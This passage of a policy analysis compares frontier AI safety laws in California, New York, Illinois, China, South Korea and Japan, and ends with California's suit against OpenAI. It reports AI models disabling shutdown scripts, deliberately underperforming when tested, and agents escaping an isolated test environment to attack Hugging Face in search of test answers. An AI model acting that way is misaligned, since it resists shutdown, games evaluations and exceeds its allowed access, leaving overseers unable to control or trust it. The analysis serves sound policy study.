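California, New York and Illinois also let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Each state requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it, so a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework breaks the law. None of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach or requires an official to approve a release.

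This approach is appealing partly because the leading developers had already written frameworks, so the law requires little that is new from them. It was also politically achievable. Goodwin recounts that SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

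### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a company that has trained or started to train a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. Only a "large frontier developer", which also exceeds the revenue threshold, must publish a framework.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. But in the text that AGORA reproduces, the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

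A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
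- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The first subject loosely links SB 53 to the technical standards. The company has to explain its approach to standards but does not have to adopt any particular one. It could presumably write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it little help in managing biological weapons risks. But if the company commits to a standard in its framework, it has to follow it. California could therefore seek a penalty from a company that wrote NIST's draft guidance on misuse into its framework and then failed to follow it, even though NIST itself cannot punish a company for ignoring the guidance.

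The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later. The ban on misleading statements might apply if the company claimed in the meantime that it still followed the old version.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, if at all. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months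 or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

#### Incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
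- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a leading model and the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also exposed a gap in SB 53 and has led to proposals to amend the law.

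#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection does not cover talking to journalists or outside testing groups.

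If a protected employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, one violation would cost at most 0.01% of a year's revenue, while the limit under the EU AI Act is 3%. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a false claim repeated in five documents might count as one violation or five.

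### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

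Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three state laws to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The table follows the text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
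|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
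| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Every two years | Every year |

The three laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost identically, so New York and Illinois share California's gap on stolen weights. But California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

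New York's main addition is a regulator that can write rules. The new office may require more reporting, including that companies send it their frameworks. Large developers pay for its work and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe, so filing is not like obtaining a safety licence. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

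In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, but it can insist that they be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Until 2028, no state will require anyone outside the developer to check whether it follows its framework.

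Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. For frontier developers, this seems more accurate than Levi and colleagues' description of them as an emerging patchwork. A company can write one framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. It would gain little by following looser rules elsewhere, because it sells the same model across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center compares the laws' likely effect to that of the EU's data protection law, which many global companies chose to follow everywhere.

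### A model covered in Europe but not in California

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU's threshold and 30% of California's.

If the company offers the model in the EU, the Commission presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the AI Act's stricter duties apply unless the company rebuts the presumption. In California, the same model is not a frontier model. If the company has never trained or begun to train a frontier model, SB 53 does not apply to the company, even if it earns billions of dollars. New York and Illinois use the same compute test, so the result would be the same there.

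If the company also has a model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer, but its framework only has to cover the larger model. California's whistleblower protection is broader and covers employees who report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including the smaller one.

Further training can bring a model under SB 53, because the law counts the compute that a developer uses to improve a model after the original training run. If the company uses another 8 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

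The lower European threshold will cover some models that pose little danger, and the higher American one will miss some very dangerous ones. The Commission can correct both kinds of error case by case, but California's agencies cannot. If a developer found a way to train a very dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the legislature would have to change the law to cover it.

### Can a developer obey a weak framework and stay within the law?

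A large developer could write a framework with a single biological threshold, which a model reaches only if it can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help. The company would test for this once, before release, and if a model reached the threshold, senior managers would meet to discuss what to do. The framework could cover all ten subjects, and the company could follow it exactly and still release a model that can guide a novice through making a known weapon, because that ability falls below the threshold.

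The company has probably not broken SB 53, which requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. An Illinois auditor might not object either, because the audit is meant to confirm that a company complies with its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York is slightly stricter because its law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A vague framework might not meet that requirement, though a weak one would if it were detailed.

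The company could still break the law by what it says, so saying less would be legally safer. If its staff had warned that the model could help novices, but the company told the public that the risk was negligible, the statement might be materially misleading. Its defence would be that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

These laws give developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for falling slightly short of an ambitious framework but not for keeping to a weak one. Company lawyers may therefore advise replacing precise commitments with phrases such as "where appropriate". Publication pushes developers towards stronger frameworks, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare a weak one with others. How much that matters depends on whether anyone with influence over the company cares.

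Obeying a weak framework also does not protect a developer from liability under other laws, because all three states preserve its existing legal duties. Someone injured by the weapon could sue the developer for negligence, and a court could find that a reasonable company would have done more than the framework required.

### The choices left to California

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. A disclosure law can produce evidence for better rules later. The report singles out three of the several decisions that determine whether it does so in practice.

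The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on training compute does fairly well on the first two criteria, whereas a company could not apply a test of a model's capabilities until it had trained the model.

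Another question is how detailed the frameworks should be. More detail would make it easier to tell whether a company had kept its word, but could also reveal security measures or discourage the company from promising much. New York's law gives an agency a general power to settle this by regulation, but SB 53 does not seem to. In California, the question may stay open until the attorney general sues a company over a framework with too little detail.

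The state's Office of Emergency Services must also decide which incident reports are urgent and which to pass on to the federal government or other agencies. Developers must report incidents, and members of the public may. The office is used to dealing with fires and earthquakes, so it will need people who can judge whether a model really deceived its developer. One of the report's authors has since joined the office.

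### Congress and the state laws

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. Both are called pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws in 2025 but failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pre-emption provision from a larger bill, and House Republicans then gave up on adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, according to DC Journal. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a case.

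In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would override laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the draft would turn the three states' common template into a single federal framework.

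If that draft became law, large developers' main duty would probably still be to publish a framework and follow it. The states' additions, particularly the Illinois audit and New York's rule-making office, would be at greater risk unless Congress copied them or let the states keep them. If a three-year ban began in early 2027, the first Illinois audits could be delayed from 2028 to 2030.

The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 would change much more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The developer with the weak framework could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed its own rules, because a court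 or regulator would ask whether those rules were reasonable. The government could also stop the release, which none of the three states can do under its frontier law.

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Its letter to Senate leaders, sent through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. If the floor required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, a state could still require them within 24.

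That warning applies more to the House draft than to the Senate one, at least as reported. A federal power to block a release would do more about a dangerous model than the three state laws combined, but only if the administration in office chose to use it. State attorneys general can act without federal permission, so the state laws are worth keeping even alongside a strong federal one.

California and New York can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois allows something similar for its whole law, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements instead.

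Senators in the talks soon disagreed about how far the bill should go, but Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still called it the most likely route to action that year. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Unless a bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

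## China, South Korea and Japan: guidance, administrative control and statute

A company can release a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois without waiting for an official's decision. In China it usually can't offer a chatbot to the public until it has assessed the service's security and filed the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). But that check mostly concerns the content a chatbot produces, and the main Chinese texts on loss of control are guidance. South Korea's statute covers very large models and provides for small fines, while Japan's AI statute provides for no fines.

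China has no general AI law. Its regulators write rules for particular technologies and uses, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. For the rest, they rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Experts have drafted broader AI laws, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, but these are only proposals.

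### Loss of control in China's safety framework

The broadest Chinese guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which compares that version to a declaration of principles. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in Version 2.0 a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of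 open-source models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete, partly because TC260 now had incidents to describe. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working on a task, models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds like the break-in at Hugging Face, though TC260 doesn't name a company. The framework lists such behaviour among the ordinary risks of AI models, alongside hallucination (producing false statements).

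The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may become unable to predict or control its pace and direction. Only months earlier, according to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, had acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

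TC260 covers agents at much greater length than before and groups their risks under permissions, planning, tools and memory. An attacker might, for instance, steal an agent's credentials or plant false information in its memory. A company can reduce many of these risks with fairly ordinary security engineering, such as giving the agent access to fewer systems. It is harder to address the risk that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system. An appendix sets out a separate risk management framework for agents.

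The framework covers much more than frontier safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why the list of risks includes other countries' export controls on technology. TC260 grades risks by factors such as where a company uses a system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. A model with modest abilities and hundreds of millions of users could therefore need more attention than it would if risks were graded by training compute.

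One of the framework's five principles, on preventing loss of control, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping used almost the same words. A Chinese company would probably notice the resemblance, but the principle mostly describes what the state should build, and a developer can't tell from it when to stop a training run.

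### What Chinese companies have pledged

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. An updated text, presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added commitments to cooperate internationally and prevent frontier risks.

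These promises resemble the commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023. They lack the main element of the Seoul commitments, a threshold at which a company would refuse to develop or release a model. Zhipu signed both pledges, so it has promised to set such thresholds, but METR's list includes no framework from it.

CAICT helps organise the alliance's work and also tests models, so it is well placed to check the pledges. Its published results have covered frontier risks unevenly. Its safety benchmark once included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Later CAICT tests were closer to the frontier risks and found that most of the coding models examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, AI Safety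 in China reported. The pledge sets no penalty for such a result.

### Filing before a public launch

The binding rules begin with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category regulators interpret broadly, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

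A company with a new chatbot first tests its training data, its model's answers and its filters. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests and ask for changes. The case then goes to the national office, which adds accepted services to a public list. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. Lawyers call this a filing rather than a licence, but in practice it works much like an approval, because a company that launches without it risks an order to suspend the service.

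The CAC and other agencies have since added rules for particular uses. Providers must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that separate measures have covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally since 15 July 2026. These measures include a ban on AI partners for minors, according to the title of AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

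Rules on agents are less advanced. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued policy opinions on developing and using them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time that China has treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. Policy opinions tell government departments what to work on and usually affect developers later, through rules and standards.

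### How standards connect guidance to law

Chinese national standards are mainly either mandatory or recommended. Companies must follow mandatory standards, which have the prefix GB, but may in principle ignore recommended ones, which have the prefix GB/T.

The labelling measures require labels, and a mandatory standard, in force since 1 September 2025, specifies how to make them. A company that uses the wrong kind of label therefore breaks a binding rule.

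The filing system depends on a recommended standard, GB/T 45654, which grew out of a TC260 document of February 2024. The 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. With 500 questions of each type, a model could answer 25 questions it should refuse, refuse 25 harmless ones, and still pass both refusal tests.

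The Interim Measures contain none of these numbers. But officials use the standard when they examine a filing, so a company that ignores it has to persuade them in some other way that its service is safe. Companies that don't sign the EU's Code of Practice are in a similar position, but developers in the EU don't need a regulator's agreement before launch.

TC260 writes both the framework and the standards, so a general concern in the framework can become part of a standard. It listed agent safety among its priorities for 2026. A TC260 report proposed eight new standards on agents, six of them for the next one to two years, according to AI Safety in China. Most of the report concerns practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If officials later use such a standard to review agents,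 its advice on human control will become close to a requirement for launch.

The people who write the standards are also close to the regulators. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new expert group whose vice-chairs include people from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

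### Is Chinese guidance really voluntary?

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, discussed the legal force of Framework 3.0 in an interview on state television. In the English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explains that the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow. The Chinese version, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), is a little stronger. In it, Wen calls the framework a ruler with which regulators can measure a company, and adds that companies therefore need to meet it themselves first.

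The regulators also plan to check on companies. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, on a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the United States, NIST has no comparable system for its voluntary guidance.

The pressure on a company varies a good deal from text to text.

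| Chinese text | Formal status | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | No penalty under the framework, but regulators may measure the company against it |
| Industry safety commitments | Pledge | Criticism, and perhaps worse relations with officials |
| GB/T 45654 on generative AI services | Recommended national standard | Delay or failure in the filing process |
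| Labelling standard | Mandatory national standard | Penalties under the labelling rules and related laws |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding rules | A warning, an order to correct the problem, or suspension of the service |

GB/T 45654 is therefore not really voluntary for a company that wants to launch a chatbot. The framework's recommendations on loss of control are closer to voluntary, at least for now. There seems to be no public case of Chinese regulators punishing a developer for neglecting them, and it isn't clear how regulators would measure compliance. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told CCTV News that China still urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. All three are easier to test than whether a model would resist being shut down.

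A Chinese company also has more reason than an American one to follow advice it could legally ignore, even if the regulator makes no threat. The regulator that guided the framework will review the company's next filing, and Legal 500 finds that the authorities have shifted their attention from writing rules to active supervision.

### Frontier risks that the binding rules miss

Suppose a Chinese developer has a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. If the developer puts the model in a public chatbot, the filing tests may include some questions about weapons, which the chatbot should refuse to answer. Passing these tests would not show whether the model has the dangerous knowledge.

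This gap is especially important in China because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights. TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. The Interim Measures regulate services that companies offer to the public, so they give the CAC much less control over a copy that someone runs on their own computers, especially abroad. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, but AI Safety in China concludes that they will not end open-weight releases.

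Some developers have gone further than the rules require. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and then published the weights. The precaution was sensible because changing what a model learns protects downloaded copies better than a filter does. But 81% is still a high score, and the company decided for itself that the model was safe enough to publish.

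The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would not cover a model that escaped from a company's test environment, though other laws on computer crime and cybersecurity could apply to the break-in. According to AI Safety in China, the revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added no duties for AI developers and did not address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

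China's binding rules on generative AI services set no threshold for training compute or dangerous abilities, and don't require tests for help with weapons, hacking skills or loss of control. The 2024 TC260 document asked developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but none of its 31 test categories covers these dangers directly. China checks public chatbots more closely before launch than the United States or the EU does, but its binding rules address severe risks less directly than California's SB 53 does.

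### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and sets rules on labelling, on "high-impact" uses such as health care and recruitment, and on the safety of the largest systems.

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a covered system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The company must also send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not require the company to publish a safety framework, so the public may learn less than the ministry does.

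The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. There is no revenue test, but the decree also requires that the system use the most advanced AI technology and that its risks have broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer may not know in advance whether the ministry will consider these conditions met.

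These conditions may explain why officials acknowledged, when the Act took effect, that it covered no model anywhere in the world. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train at least one Grok model, so the officials either did not accept such estimates or thought the model failed one of the other tests. Developers have released much stronger models since January, and the ministry will find it increasingly hard to maintain that none of them qualifies.

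The first models covered by the Act will probably be American, because South Korean developers have generally trained theirs with much less compute and the Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for example if it averages a million daily users there. The representative submits the company's safety results.

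#### Small fines and a grace period

The ministry can investigate a company that neglects its safety duties and order it to stop or correct the violation. It can fine the company only if the company disobeys that order. Failing to appoint a required representative can lead to a fine without such an order.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is roughly 50 times that. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the South Korean fine would be 0.0002% of that revenue, so it would hardly affect a decision to release a model. A public order from the ministry would probably matter more, because customers and other governments would see it.

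The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would not fine companies and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Unless it changes this plan, fines will not begin before late January 2027. The duties are already in force, so a company with a covered model has reason to prepare its report to the minister now.

The Act gives the ministry a legal basis for demanding information and ordering changes, which Britain's government still lacks. This makes it more than symbolic, even though the fine is tiny and the threshold at first covered nobody. Legislators could raise the fine later without designing a new system.

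### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's legislature passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and the whole law was in force by September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. The law created a strategic headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan.

The law has no compute threshold, required tests or fines. Companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16 the government studies cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can respond with guidance, advice and information. For example, if criminals had used a developer's model, officials could ask what happened, recommend better safeguards and warn other companies. They could not use this law to fine the developer or take the model off the market.

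The AI Guidelines for Business give more detail. Two ministries first published them in April 2024 and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines are for developers and for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their work, and they cover subjects including safety, privacy and accountability. For the most advanced systems, they refer companies to the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process. Each company decides how to apply the advice to its own risks, and no authority certifies that it has done so.

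Japanese officials have long steered companies through informal advice, and many companies follow it to keep good relations with the ministries that regulate them. The strong Japanese turnout for the G7's reporting scheme suggests that a request can be enough to get companies to act. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company unfavourably because it ignored such advice. Japanese guidance is therefore more voluntary than guidance from China's CAC, which officials may use as a standard for judging companies.

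Cooperation may also make companies more willing to discuss their mistakes with officials, who can't fine them. This approach is weaker with foreign developers, whose staff and most important regulators are elsewhere. An American company that wanted to release a risky model would have to weigh Japanese advice against delaying the release everywhere. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and crime, still apply if the model causes harm.

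### The three countries compared

The table applies the four questions to each country's main rules and guidance.

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Providers of public generative AI services; the framework addresses developers and users generally | Companies whose systems pass 10^26 FLOP and meet the decree's other conditions | Companies that develop, provide or use AI |
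| May a developer decline? | Not the binding measures; formally yes for the framework and recommended standards | No | It must cooperate under the law, but may decline the guidelines |
| What follows from a breach? | Correction orders, suspension or penalties under other laws | An order, then up to 30 million won for disobeying it; fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Guidance and advice, with no fine |
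| Who checks? | The CAC, before and after launch | The Ministry of Science and ICT, from companies' reports and its own investigations | Ministries can study incidents, but nobody routinely checks compliance |

A developer planning to offer the same very capable model in all three countries would notice the Chinese rules first, because they could delay its launch by months. In the South Korean report, the developer would have to answer more useful questions about severe risks, if the ministry agreed that the model was covered. In Japan, the developer could launch first and discuss the risks with officials afterwards.

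## How courts and regulators can enforce a voluntary promise: the OpenAI case

Japan's AI law has no fines, but a developer there, as in most countries, can still be sued if its model hurts someone. Courts can apply existing laws on deception, carelessness and public hazards to an AI company, with or without a statute on frontier models. In such a case, a voluntary text can matter as evidence, even though nobody could sue a company simply for ignoring it. California began to test this in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

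### Four routes from a promise to a court

Deception law is the most direct way to enforce a voluntary promise. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state's attorney general must show that a company's statement was likely to mislead the public, but need not show that the company meant to mislead or that a customer lost money. In a complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the attorney general used this law to seek a court order and a penalty for each act of unfair competition. The law can also apply to a company's statements about its own conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a deception case proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

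A statement must be definite enough to be false before it can support a claim of deception. Courts usually dismiss statements like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, vague praise that no reasonable person relies on. A promise also isn't a lie just because the company later drops it. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man in Hawaii who sued the company complained that it had abandoned key safety commitments, but a company that announces such a change has arguably misled nobody. The legal risk is greater if it continues to publish a promise it has stopped keeping. Private plaintiffs in California must also have lost money or property themselves.

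In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the harm. A voluntary standard can help show what a reasonable company would do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, barges sank in a storm after the tugs towing them missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeal court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that followed an industry standard could likewise lose a case if the standard was too weak.

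A negligence claim requires that somebody has already been hurt. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and if a criminal used the model, the developer will blame the criminal.

Public nuisance law covers substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as the use of a river or road. It suits a risk that has not yet caused a disaster, because the state does not have to identify an injured person and a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger. Judges disagree about how broadly the law applies. California's courts made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court in 2021 threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. A defendant can also argue that it has already fixed the problem.

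Contract law requires an agreement, a breach and usually a loss. A pledge to the whole world is rarely a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. It can become one if a customer or government writes it into a signed agreement, although normally only the parties can enforce it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed such an agreement with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. The binding deal included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

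Lawyers often combine these routes because a case that fails on one may succeed on another. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users includes claims of deception, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

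Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts.

The damage was small compared with the disasters that frontier safety documents describe, but the incident was serious because a leading developer lost control of hundreds of agents and did not notice.

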